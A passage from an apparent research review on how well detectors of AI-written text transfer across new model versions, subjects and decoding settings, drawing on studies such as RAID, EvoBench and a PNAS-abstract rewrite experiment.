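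Pudasaini and colleagues trained classifiers on two public datasets. PAN CLEF contains essays, news and fiction, with AI texts from GPT-4o and other models. COLING is over 20 times larger and covers more subjects and models, including GPT-4, Claude, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2. They then ran the best classifier for each dataset on text from GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Test | Detector trained on PAN CLEF | Detector trained on COLING |
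|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 texts missed | 23.25% | 3.42% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 texts missed | 0.76% | 3.51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro texts missed | 0.43% | 18.40% |
| Human texts flagged, on the detector's own dataset | 6% | 74% |

The first three rows don't establish that the two detectors have opposite blind spots, because the test of the three later models contained no human text, and a detector that flagged every text would miss no AI text. The last row, from a different test, shows that the COLING detector wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts (74%) on its own dataset. Its low miss rates on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 are therefore weak evidence that it recognises those models. It flagged 82% of Gemini 3 Pro's texts, not much more than the share of human texts it flagged.

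The PAN CLEF detector's results are more informative, because it flagged only 6% of human texts on its own dataset. It caught almost everything from DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, although its training data probably included no models from either developer. The Gemini result is based on 228 texts, of which the detector missed one. It missed nearly a quarter of the text from GPT-5.2, so having OpenAI's older GPT-4o in the training data did not guarantee accurate detection.

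Pudasaini and colleagues used SHAP, which divides a classifier's score among its inputs, to find which measurements most affected each detector's decisions. For the PAN CLEF detector, the most important was the variety of parts of speech. For the COLING detector, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how far a file-compression program could shrink the text, which reflects repetition.

Paragraph count is a weak basis for judging authorship. In the COLING test, the AI texts the detector caught and the human texts it wrongly flagged both had a median of one paragraph, while the human texts it cleared had a median of 17. The AI texts it missed averaged 13 paragraphs, compared with five for those it caught. A model that breaks its answers into many short paragraphs could therefore pass as human, and so could any model whose user asked for that layout. This might be why the detector missed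 more of Gemini 3 Pro's text, but Pudasaini and colleagues analysed the detector's errors only on the COLING texts.

The choice of classifier also mattered. On a third dataset, whose AI text came from GPT-3.5 and Claude, the PAN CLEF detector had an average F1 score of 64 out of 100. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of flagged texts that are AI-written. A combination of four classifiers, all trained on the PAN CLEF data, scored 94.6 on the same texts. Such differences are expected if Ren and colleagues' argument about training data is right.

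### Detectors that transferred well

Not every experiment finds large losses. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained detectors on HC3, a collection of questions, each with a human answer and a ChatGPT answer. They paired human and AI answers of similar length so that a detector couldn't use length to tell them apart. They then gave questions from HC3 to five open models whose text the detectors hadn't been trained on: TinyLlama, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3.1 8B and two sizes of Qwen2.5.

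The RoBERTa-based detector had an AUROC between 0.976 and 0.993 on all five models. At a threshold that caught 95% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers, it flagged 3% of human answers. All five models were post-trained assistants, like ChatGPT, so these results fit the idea that assistants share a style that a detector can learn from any one of them.

Other detectors trained on the same data did worse. The one based on BERT, an older relative of RoBERTa, had an AUROC of 0.917 on the smaller Qwen model. It was further behind RoBERTa than it may seem from that score, because it had to flag a third of human answers to catch 95% of Qwen's.

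Baidya and colleagues expected detectors to lose more accuracy on models whose text was further from ChatGPT's, which they measured by comparing the language model DeBERTa's internal representations of the texts. But the two Qwen models, which were closest to ChatGPT on most of the measures, generally caused the largest losses. Llama 3.1 8B was the furthest on one measure, yet the RoBERTa detector lost almost no accuracy on it. The study compared only five models, and the correlations were mostly too weak to rule out chance, so it doesn't establish that similar models are harder to detect. It does suggest that overall similarity is a poor way to predict which models a detector will work on. A general measure of similarity includes differences between texts that the detector doesn't use.

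A shared family name also doesn't reliably predict whether a detector trained on one model will work on another. In a further test, Baidya and colleagues trained simple classifiers on numerical summaries of the texts' meaning. One trained on Llama 2 13B had an AUROC of 0.992 on that model but 0.818 on Llama 3.1 8B. One trained on the larger Qwen2.5 model had an AUROC of 0.941 on the smaller one. The Qwen models are two sizes of one release, like most of the siblings in Pu and colleagues' experiment, while the two Llama models come from different releases. Ren and colleagues test transfer between releases more thoroughly, using a matrix of 23 model versions.

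### Changing the subject instead of the model

These experiments can isolate the effect of the generator because they keep everything else the same, but that also makes them narrow. Pu and colleagues' detectors were given only short continuations of news, reviews and encyclopedia articles, and Baidya and colleagues' RoBERTa detector was trained on about 37,000 answers to questions. Emi and Spero's commercial detector could draw on far more human text, and in the company's own test it detected nearly all the text from seven models whose output it had not been trained on. The small experiments are better at showing what makes a detector fail than at predicting how often a commercial one will. Benchmarks such as RAID, which run finished detectors on text from many models, are more useful for predicting that.

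In practice, the subject and the kind of text often change along with the model. Baidya and colleagues also ran their HC3 detectors on answers to questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The DeBERTa detector's AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.61 on the five open models, close to chance. The ELECTRA detector's AUROC stayed between 0.91 and 0.97.

Baidya and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's collapse to the change of domain, but about 69% of the questions in HC3 come from the same Reddit forum, so their subject and style can't have changed very much. The dataset did change, including how its compilers had collected and prepared the human answers. DeBERTa's scores also differed mainly on the human answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, these averaged 0.22 in HC3 and 0.85 in the ELI5 data, while AI answers scored almost 1 in both. A new generator can't have caused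 this difference, since it doesn't affect how the detector scores human writing.

The generator still made a difference. The same DeBERTa detector had an AUROC of 0.876 on ELI5 answers written by Mistral 7B. It scored human answers so high that AI answers had little room to score higher, and of the six models, apparently only Mistral wrote answers that still tended to do so. Accuracy on the Mistral test was only 57%, because most human answers scored above the usual threshold of 0.5 and were classified as AI.

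In *C-HAT-Bench*, a Chinese benchmark, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026) varied the generator and the subject separately with the same two detectors. They started from 5,000 human texts, split equally among news, law, literature, encyclopedia articles and answers to questions. Six models produced AI versions: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some versions were entirely new, and others were rewrites or human texts in which a model had filled gaps.

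One detector, AIGC-detector-zhv2, is a classifier based on a Chinese version of RoBERTa. The other, IMBD, adjusts a language model to assign higher probabilities to words in a machine-like style, then uses those probabilities to score the text. Yang and colleagues trained each detector on one generator at a time and tested it on all six, which gives a six-by-six matrix of accuracies for each detector.

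Both detectors did well on text from the model they were trained on. Their accuracy on text from other models depended heavily on which model had supplied the training text, and the best choice differed between the two detectors. GPT-5.5 was the most useful training source for AIGC-detector-zhv2 and the least useful for IMBD. Training on Kimi K2.6 hurt AIGC-detector-zhv2's accuracy on other models but had no comparable effect on IMBD. Desai and colleagues' attribution test suggests that Kimi K2.6 had a recognisable style of its own, which a classifier might learn at the expense of more widely shared traits.

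Accuracy also fell sharply when the detector was tested on a different subject from the one it trained on. When AIGC-detector-zhv2 trained on news, it averaged 87.5% accuracy on the other four subjects. When it trained on answers to questions, it averaged 79.9%, and scored only 61.8% on legal texts. Detectors trained on other subjects had their lowest average accuracy on literature, at 78.2%, although a detector trained on literature did fairly well on the other subjects, averaging 85.4%.

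These figures are optimistic because Yang and colleagues used the labelled test texts to choose a new threshold for every combination of training and test data. They picked the threshold with the largest difference between detection rate and false positive rate. A user checking text from an unfamiliar model or on an unfamiliar subject has no such labels and must keep the old threshold. DeBERTa's results on ELI5 show how much keeping the old threshold can matter.

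The 61.8% on legal texts is close to RoBERTa's 60% on BLOOMz, but well above the 42.7% on GPT-4 that Pu and colleagues measured after removing GPT-3 and GPT-4 from the training mixture. In Xia and colleagues' study, changing the subject could lower accuracy more than changing the model. A new model affects only the miss rate, but a new subject or dataset can also raise the false positive rate. When both change, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the detector is missing the new model's text or wrongly flagging more human text.

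## Experiments that follow detectors through successive model releases

When a developer releases a new version of a model, detectors have to classify its text before their builders have collected any examples of it. In an early test, *M4* (2023) found that a detector trained on answers ChatGPT wrote in March 2023 still worked on those ChatGPT wrote to the same questions that September. But the test covered only one product over six months.

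In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tested detectors on text from three years of model releases. They had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts published between 2009 and 2018 in PNAS, a journal that covers all the sciences. Fourteen versions were OpenAI's, from the GPT-4 of June 2023 to three GPT-5.6 models of June 2026. Five were Alibaba's, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3.8. The other four were Meta's Llama 3.1, Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Maverick and Muse-Glimmer, a small open-weight model from August 2026. Nakajima and Mizuno left out Claude because of Anthropic's requirements for the use of its output, and they didn't test Gemini.

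Each model first reduced an abstract to bullet points, then expanded the points into a new abstract. Nakajima and Mizuno converted curly quotation marks, long dashes and formatting codes to the plain characters used in the journal's records, so that a detector couldn't identify the rewrites by their typography. The conversion changed 46% of the rewrites.

Each detector was a RoBERTa model fine-tuned on 3,164 human abstracts and one rewrite of each, then tested on 791 other papers. Its threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of a separate batch of human abstracts. Everything was repeated with ten random splits of the papers, and the figures below are averages over those splits. Every detector had the same amount of training data, so differences between detectors come from which model versions supplied the rewrites.

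Rewrites are hard to detect because they keep the human author's content. Four public detectors that weren't trained on these abstracts, including Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites from every model version. The purpose-built detectors, by contrast, were trained on the same journal and prompts as the test, so when one of them fails on a new version, a change of subject or prompt can't be the reason.

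### Four ways to maintain a detector

Nakajima and Mizuno compared four training sets for judging each version's rewrites. All the training text came from the company that made the version being tested.

| Training data | Situation it imitates | Rewrites caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The version itself | The builder has full access to the model | Median of 99.9% |
| The version and all earlier ones | The builder retrains as soon as a version comes out | Median of 99.3% |
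| Only the earlier versions | New text arrives before the builder has examples of it | At least 85.5% for 18 of 20 versions, but 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer |
| Only the company's first version in the study | The builder never updates the detector | At most 0.6% for GPT-5 and later when trained on GPT-4, but 86% for Qwen3.8 when trained on Qwen2.5 |

In practice, detectors are commonly trained only on earlier versions. The results cover 20 versions because each company's first version had no predecessor in the study. The median detection rate was 95.4% for the 18 versions where detection didn't collapse, so most releases reduced detection only slightly. Detectors trained on earlier versions still caught 94.7% of Qwen3's rewrites and 99.2% of Llama 4 Maverick's, although both models had a different architecture from their predecessors.

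A builder who kept retraining the detector would have seen only a brief collapse on GPT-5. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1 three months later, the training data could include GPT-5's rewrites, and the retrained detector caught 85.5% of GPT-5.1's. Only about 450 of its 3,164 training rewrites came from GPT-5, because seven versions contributed roughly equal numbers. The detector trained only on GPT-4 never regained its earlier detection rate.

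The collapses persist when the allowed false positive rate is raised from 1% to 5%. At 5%, detectors trained on earlier versions caught only 57.9% of GPT-5's rewrites and 14.0% of Muse-Glimmer's. A much simpler detector, which adds up evidence from the words in each sentence, did even worse at the original 1% rate, catching 4.4% of GPT-5's rewrites and 1.8% of Muse-Glimmer's.

Nakajima and Mizuno also tried two one-step prompts on 500 abstracts, asking the model either to rewrite the abstract in academic language or to improve the clarity and coherence of the writing. Detectors trained on earlier versions caught 6% to 8% of GPT-5's rewrites and 7% to 15% of Muse-Glimmer's. The clarity rewrites were harder to detect overall. Even detectors trained on the version they were tested on caught a median of only 75.9% of these rewrites, compared with 97.3% for the two-step prompt with the same amount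 of training data.

The 3.8% detection rate for Muse-Glimmer overstates the risk for developers who train detectors on text from several companies' models. That figure comes from a detector trained on text from three Llama models, the newest of them 16 months older than Muse-Glimmer. When Nakajima and Mizuno drew the same number of rewrites from all 22 earlier versions instead, the detector caught 42.5% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. It still missed most of them, as did Pangram's commercial detector. For GPT-5, including text from other companies made almost no difference. A detector trained on all 11 earlier versions in the study caught 26.7%, about the same as one trained on OpenAI's alone.

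### Transfer follows generations more than companies

Nakajima and Mizuno then trained one detector on each version and tested it on all 23. A detector trained on one model often worked about as well on models that other companies released around the same time, but often did not on models of a different generation from the same company. The detector trained on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o caught 99.5% of the rewrites by Llama 3.3, which Meta released within weeks of that version. The detector trained on GPT-4 caught 0.2% of the rewrites by GPT-5.4.

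Knowing that a detector was trained on "GPT" text is therefore not enough to predict whether it will work on a particular GPT model. How much the writing changed between versions matters more than whether they share a name. Baidya and colleagues' results for two Llama releases suggested the same.

Detectors trained on new models can also miss text from old ones. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites. In 47 of the 104 pairs of versions that the same company released on different dates, the detector trained on the earlier version caught less than half of the later version's rewrites. In 41 pairs, the detector trained on the later version caught less than half of the earlier version's rewrites.

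A developer who replaces a detector's old training examples with new ones may fix detection of the latest model but lose the ability to detect an older one, and a test on only the latest model won't show the loss. This matters to anyone who checks a backlog of essays or papers, because these may contain text from models that have since been replaced. People can also keep running old open-weight models.

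### Change in vocabulary as a warning sign

Nakajima and Mizuno looked for a property of the text that would predict where transfer fails, and tried vocabulary. For each version, they combined all its rewrites and calculated each word's share of the total. They compared the shares for two versions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or JSD. With $P$ and $Q$ for the two sets of word frequencies and $M$ for their average,

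$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For word frequencies it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_w P(w)\log_2\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}$$

The JSD is 0 if both versions use every word equally often, and 1 if they have no words in common.

Suppose that the vocabulary consists of two words, "show" and "reveal". One version uses "show" 80% of the time and "reveal" 20%, and the other does the reverse. Their average is 50% for each word, so

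$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5}+0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5}\approx0.542-0.264=0.278$$

The calculation for $Q$ gives the same number, so the JSD is 0.278. If the second version had used "show" 70% of the time, the JSD would be only about 0.01. With real vocabularies, the sum runs over many thousands of words. Because all 23 versions rewrote the same abstracts, the comparison mostly reflects how the models write rather than their subject matter.

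For each of the 253 possible pairs of versions, Nakajima and Mizuno compared the JSD with the average of the two detection rates, one for each direction of transfer. The rank correlation was −0.85, where −1 would mean that a pair with a larger JSD always had a lower detection rate. It was −0.92 for versions from the same company and −0.74 for versions from different companies. It was still −0.79 after adjusting for the time between releases, so the result isn't just due to older models differing more from newer ones. The two versions on which detection collapsed, Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, were also the two whose vocabulary was furthest from that of their closest predecessor.

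This doesn't prove that the change in vocabulary caused the failures. Changes in training may also alter a model's sentence structure and tone, which can affect RoBERTa's predictions too, and the study didn't test a change in vocabulary alone. The simple word-based detector is an exception. It uses only word choice, so its collapse shows that the change in vocabulary was large enough to make a detector of that kind fail.

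Other measures of similarity have predicted transfer with mixed success. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two models' sentences apart and used its error rate to measure how similar the models were. Across pairs of five recent models, the error rate correlated at 0.755 with how well detectors transferred. They call the result suggestive because some pairs didn't fit. Baidya and colleagues found little relation between similarity and transfer, but their best detector had few failures to predict.

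The JSD is still an easy warning sign to calculate, since a builder needs only a sample of rewrites from the new model. Deciding how large a JSD should cause concern is harder. The study included only two collapses, and the values depend on the texts, so a cutoff that worked for PNAS abstracts might not work for student essays.

### The cost of covering every version

Even a builder who has text from all 23 versions faces a trade-off between catching AI text and wrongly flagging human text. One option is to run 23 separate detectors and flag an abstract if any of them does. Nakajima and Mizuno found that this catches nearly all AI-rewritten abstracts, including 98.6% of Muse-Glimmer's. But while each detector flags 1% of human-written abstracts, together they flagged 11.9%.

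If the detectors made their mistakes independently, the combined rate would have been higher still:

$$1-0.99^{23}\approx20.6\%$$

The actual rate was lower because the detectors often flagged the same human abstracts. It was 1.4% with one detector and still rose each time another was added for a new release.

The other option is a single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 versions. It flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts and missed a median of 2.8% of each version's rewrites. But it missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, even though its training data included rewrites from that version. The detector trained on Muse-Glimmer alone missed 2.6% of them.

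One possible reason for the misses is that the mixture contained too little of Muse-Glimmer's text. It had one rewrite per paper, so only about 138 came from each version. Nakajima and Mizuno then trained the detector on every available rewrite, over 3,000 from each version. It still missed an average of 37.9% of Muse-Glimmer's test rewrites, ranging from 10.7% to 74.7% depending on how the papers were split. Some detectors trained this way on nine or more versions missed most rewrites from the versions they were trained on. The learning rate and number of passes were the same as for the smaller training set, and better settings might have produced a better detector. The experiment shows that adding data doesn't always fix the problem, but it doesn't rule out a single detector that covers all 23 versions.

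The separate detectors did better once they shared a single threshold. Nakajima and Mizuno put the 23 detectors on the same scale by converting each one's score to a percentile among that detector's scores for human abstracts. They took the highest percentile as the abstract's score, then set a threshold that about 1% of human abstracts exceeded.

| Method | Human abstracts flagged | Median share of rewrites caught | Muse-Glimmer's rewrites caught |
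|---|---|---|---|
| 23 detectors, each with its own threshold | 11.9% | 100% | 98.6% |
| 23 detectors with a joint threshold | 1.1% | 99.3% | 83.6% |
| One detector trained on the mixture | 0.8% | 97.2% | 66.2% |

The combined detectors outperformed the single one at nearly the same false positive rate, most clearly on Muse-Glimmer. Gromadzki and colleagues found the opposite, but they did not adjust their combined system's threshold to limit false positives, and their specialist detectors had to distinguish one model's text from another's, which is harder.

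A joint threshold cut false positives by about nine-tenths, but it raised the share of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites that the system missed from 1.4% to 16.4%. Running 23 detectors on every text also takes more computing than running one.

### Smaller updates within a model family

The largest drops Nakajima and Mizuno found came with new generations of models. In *EvoBench*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked at more frequent updates. They tested 14 existing detectors on 29 models from seven families, including successive versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude, Qwen and Llama 3. For each model, they used 150 human and 150 AI texts in each of five categories: news, fiction, answers to medical questions, social media posts and peer reviews.

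The table gives the average AUROC of two of the detectors on an early and a late model version. RADAR is a trained detector whose examples of AI text came from Vicuna, and Fast-DetectGPT is zero-shot.

| Change of version | Fast-DetectGPT | RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, June 2023 to April 2024 | 0.78 to 0.77 | 0.83 to 0.76 |
| GPT-4o, May to November 2024 | 0.80 to 0.73 | 0.79 to 0.75 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet to the October 2024 Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 to 0.76 | 0.80 to 0.73 |
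| Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.91 to 0.65 | 0.84 to 0.82 |
| Qwen1.5 7B to Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 to 0.83 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B to Llama 3.3 70B | 0.89 to 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.81 |

The same model update can greatly reduce one detector's performance and barely affect another's. Fast-DetectGPT lost 26 points between Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, while RADAR lost two. Between the first and last GPT-4 versions, RADAR lost seven points and Fast-DetectGPT lost one. The size of the drop also depends on the kind of text. On peer reviews, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.94 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.46 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, slightly worse than chance, but on news it was still 0.84 for the newer model.

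Yu and colleagues conclude that all 14 detectors struggle with evolving models. They score each detector by its average change in AUROC from a family's reference version to its other versions, reduced slightly if the changes vary a lot. By this measure, 13 of the 14 detectors got worse across the GPT-4o versions, but 12 improved across the Llama 3 models and 10 across the Qwen models. No detector held steady on every family. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, because average AUROC moved by up to two points when Yu and colleagues generated a second set of texts from the same models.

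They explain the losses as overfitting to the versions that researchers usually test. That may be true of trained detectors, but Fast-DetectGPT isn't trained on any generator's text. A better explanation for its losses is that newer models write less like GPT-J and GPT-Neo, the 2021 models it uses to score text.

Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so these models can also change without a release from the original developer. Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC was 0.95 on Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.87 on WizardMath, a version that another developer retrained for mathematics. It fell to between 0.61 and 0.78 on three models made by pruning Llama 2, which means removing parts of the network to shrink it. Using a pruned Llama model as the scoring model raised the average for these three from 0.68 to 0.89, but that scoring model was apparently also one of the three generators, which favours Fast-DetectGPT.

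Yu and colleagues suggest training a detector on text from the first version in each model family so that it generalises to later ones. When they added text from the first GPT-4 to the training set of a detector called Text Fluoroscopy, the detector's average AUROC on three later GPT-4 versions rose from 0.81 to 0.86. Doing the same with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet raised AUROC by less than 0.02 on every later version. The added text also made the training set larger, which could account for some of the improvement.

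Their GPT models end with GPT-4o, so they don't include GPT-5, which caused the most trouble for Nakajima and Mizuno's OpenAI detectors. One of those detectors, trained only on the first GPT-4, caught almost nothing from GPT-5 onward. Training on a family's first version may help with minor updates, but it helps little with a new generation that writes differently.

### Adapting a detector to unlabelled text

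Retraining requires labelled examples, so it always lags behind a release. Ren and colleagues propose test-time adaptation, in which a detector learns from the unlabelled texts that people submit to it. A single text from a new model may be hard to recognise, but if many people use that model, a batch of submissions will contain a group of texts that resemble one another and differ from known human writing.

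The method requires a collection of text known to be human and a batch of unlabelled submissions. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the batch that people wrote, with $H$ for human text and $G$ for the new model's text, as before. If $S$ is the set of texts that a classifier calls human, the share of the batch that it calls human is

$$U(S)=\lambda H(S)+(1-\lambda)\,G(S)$$

If the classifier must call all known human text human, then $H(S)=1$ and the share of the batch it calls human becomes $\lambda+(1-\lambda)\,G(S)$. This share is smallest when $G(S)=0$, which means the classifier calls none of the new model's text human. The builder can therefore look for the classifier that calls all the known human text human but as little of the batch as possible. Many classifiers fit the same training data, and this rule excludes those that mistake some of the new model's text for human text, because they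 call more of the batch human than necessary.

The argument assumes that some classifier can separate the two kinds of text perfectly and that the human texts in the batch resemble the known ones. In practice, Ren and colleagues' detector alternates between two steps:

1. It estimates how much of the batch is human by looking at scores so human-like that AI text presumably never gets them. If 40% of known human texts score above some level but only 20% of the batch does, about half of the batch is human.
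2. It sets aside that share of the batch, choosing the most human-like texts, and trains on the rest as if they were labelled AI.

A second variant also uses labelled text from an older model.

Ren and colleagues tested both variants on sentences from scientific abstracts that gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.3, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Next and GPT-5.5 had rewritten. Ordinary detectors did poorly on text from models missing from their training data. When given unlabelled text from a new model, both variants performed about as well as a detector trained on labelled text from that model, and sometimes better.

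They also ran the experiment on GPT-2, MPT, MPT-Chat (MPT after post-training) and a chat version of Llama, four older models from the RAID benchmark. The table shows the share of AI texts that each detector caught. The last row gives the results of adapting to unlabelled text from the model being tested.

| Training data | GPT-2 | MPT | Llama Chat | MPT-Chat | Human texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
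| GPT-2 | 100% | 97% | 74% | 78% | 12% |
| MPT | 85% | 99% | 47% | 42% | 3% |
| Llama Chat | 55% | 41% | 100% | 90% | 7% |
| MPT-Chat | 46% | 66% | 97% | 100% | 9% |
| Unlabelled text from the tested model | 97% | 97% | 99% | 99% | 3% to 13% |

Ordinary detectors transferred well between the two base models, GPT-2 and MPT, and between the two chat models, Llama and MPT-Chat. They transferred much worse between a base model and a chat model, even between MPT and MPT-Chat. Detectors trained on Llama's text were better at catching MPT-Chat's text than detectors trained on MPT's text. This fits Pu and colleagues' finding that a detector can fail when its training data contains no text from post-trained models.

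Adaptation removed most of these gaps, but under favourable conditions, because half the text in each batch of AI and human writing came from a single new model. The experiments on new models didn't test batches with only a few AI texts from several models, which a teacher or journal might receive. The detector also needs a fresh batch whenever the models change. Ren and colleagues tested another adaptation method, ConDA, which did well on the model that supplied its unlabelled text but poorly on models absent from both its labelled and unlabelled data.

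Adaptation could also increase false accusations, because the method protects only human writing that resembles the known examples. If a journal starts to receive papers on an unfamiliar subject, the human-written ones may form a distinct group in the batch, just as text from a new model would. Ren and colleagues didn't test what happens when human writing and the models change at the same time.

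Their detectors also used a threshold of 0.5 instead of one set for a low false positive rate. On the RAID texts, the detector adapted to MPT-Chat flagged an average of 13% of human texts, with reported bounds of 3% and 47%. These results don't show that adaptation would work at the 1% false positive rate that Nakajima and Mizuno used.

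## Benchmarks that score detectors on many models

Most of the experiments so far involved training new detectors to study why detectors fail. A shared benchmark instead lets testers run many finished detectors on the same human texts and the same AI texts from each generator, to see which detectors work on which models.

### Twelve detectors on eleven models

For RAID, Dugan and colleagues started with about 15,000 human-written texts: news articles, Wikipedia entries, scientific abstracts, recipes, Reddit posts, poems, book summaries and film reviews. They gave each text's title to 11 models and asked for a text of the same kind. The models were GPT-2 XL, GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4, two Cohere models, the chat version of Llama 2 70B, and the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and MPT-30B.

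They ran 12 existing detectors on the results, setting each detector's threshold to flag 5% of the human texts. The table shows the share of AI texts that each of six detectors caught. The top two are trained detectors, the middle two are zero-shot, and GPTZero and Originality are commercial products. The figures exclude RAID's deliberately disguised texts.

| Detector | GPT-2 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Mistral base | Mistral chat | MPT base | MPT chat | All 11 models |
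|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 | 96.3% | 53.7% | 33.8% | 47.6% | 60.5% | 52.6% | 41.6% | 56.7% |
| RADAR | 64.7% | 82.1% | 76.0% | 54.1% | 83.6% | 58.0% | 76.5% | 70.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1% | 96.1% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 81.3% | 45.3% | 57.1% | 73.6% |
| Binoculars | 68.9% | 99.6% | 91.9% | 62.3% | 91.7% | 45.2% | 70.8% | 79.6% |
| GPTZero | 38.8% | 99.4% | 97.1% | 28.9% | 95.6% | 24.8% | 85.9% | 66.5% |
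| Originality | 99.1% | 98.2% | 89.9% | 71.0% | 95.5% | 58.1% | 76.2% | 85.0% |

GPTZero caught nearly all the text from ChatGPT and GPT-4 but missed three-quarters of the text from MPT's base version. Zero-shot detectors' results also varied widely between models. Binoculars, for example, caught almost all the text from ChatGPT but less than half of the text from the same MPT model.

Dugan and colleagues suggest that outsiders can use such a pattern to infer which models a company trained its detector on. GPTZero's scores look like those of a detector trained mostly on chat models. But zero-shot detectors also did worse on base models, so a low score on a base model is weak evidence about a detector's training data.

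RAID has chat and non-chat versions of Mistral, MPT and a Cohere model, which makes 36 comparisons across the 12 detectors. The chat version was easier to detect in 33 of them. The three exceptions all involve MPT, and two of them involve detectors trained on text from GPT-2, a base model. The overall pattern agrees with what Anand and colleagues found for commercial detectors.

Even a detector's average score for a single model can hide a large failure on one kind of text. RADAR caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews, and it did badly on the other models' film reviews too. A user who saw only its 82.1% average for ChatGPT would not know to avoid it for reviews.

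### The same model with different settings

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a decoding method then picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, while sampling picks one at random according to the probabilities. Dugan and colleagues generated text both ways and found that detectors did substantially better on the greedy text.

For the open models, they also produced a version of each text with a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. Before a model calculates probabilities, it gives each token $i$ a raw score $x_i$. The penalty divides the score of any token that has already appeared by a number $\theta$, which was 1.2 in RAID:

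$$p_i\propto\exp(x_i/\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i=\begin{cases}1.2 & \text{if token } i \text{ has already appeared}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the two leading candidates are "important", with a score of 3.0, and "useful", with 2.6. Greedy decoding would choose "important". If that word has already appeared, its score drops to 2.5 and greedy decoding chooses "useful". If the model samples between the two words, the chance of "important" falls from about 60% to 48%.

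The penalty cut the detection rate by up to 38 percentage points. It pushes a model away from its own most likely words, which makes the text less predictable to zero-shot detectors. MPT's base texts had an average perplexity of 14.0, as estimated by a small Llama model, compared with 9.1 for human texts and 3.4 for ChatGPT's. A detector that looks for predictable text would therefore tend to classify MPT's texts as human. The MPT texts include sampled as well as penalised ones, so the penalty isn't the only cause of their high perplexity.

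On news articles, each detector's best and worst results differed in both the model and its settings. Binoculars caught every text that GPT-4 wrote with greedy decoding and 0.1% of those that Mistral's base version wrote with sampling and the penalty. Fast-DetectGPT caught 100% of the same GPT-4 texts and 0% of those that MPT's base version wrote with sampling and the penalty. Originality's detection rate ranged from 100% to 14%.

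The penalty also complicates RAID's comparison of open and closed models. Closed models don't offer this setting, although some have similar ones, so Dugan and colleagues could apply it only to the open models. Half of the texts from Mistral, MPT, Llama and GPT-2 were generated with the penalty, and none of those from ChatGPT or GPT-4 were. Some of the gap between MPT and GPT-4 in the table therefore comes from the settings. The base and chat versions of Mistral had the same settings, so that comparison is fairer. The penalty also doesn't defeat detectors on every model. GPTZero caught 98.5% of the Llama 2 texts and Binoculars caught 97.6%, even though half of those texts were generated with it.

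A detector's accuracy on Llama or Mistral text generated with default settings may be a poor guide to its accuracy on text from the same model with other settings. Testers should therefore record the decoding method as well as the model version.

### How the mix of models changes the ranking

The extra versions also give open models more weight in RAID's overall score. Each open model supplies four texts per title, while each closed model supplies two, so GPT-2 counts as much as ChatGPT and GPT-4 together. Open models make up about 71% of the AI texts.

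Most people who worry about AI writing are concerned with chat assistants. Four leading detectors rank differently when their scores are averaged over only RAID's six chat models, with each model weighted equally.

| Detector | Caught from all 11 models | Caught from the six chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 85.0% | 90.9% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| Winston | 71.0% | 92.7% |
| GPTZero | 66.5% | 91.9% |

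The 18.5-point gap between Originality and GPTZero disappears. It came almost entirely from models that few people would use to write an essay. Originality is still the better choice for checking text from base models, so neither average is right for every user.

More generally, detector rankings depend on the test set. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil used seven English test sets to evaluate 15 detection models from six systems, plus seven detectors they trained themselves, and found that no system was best in every area.

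### Finding AI passages in mixed texts

RAID contains only texts that are wholly human or wholly AI, as GPTZero notes in *AI Research*. *LLMTrace* also includes English and Russian texts that mix human and AI writing. Some are human texts in which a model filled gaps or wrote the ending, and others are AI texts that people edited. Filling the gaps was too difficult for weaker models, so the researchers used only OpenAI and Gemini models for that task. This is partly why those two families dominate the mixed test set.

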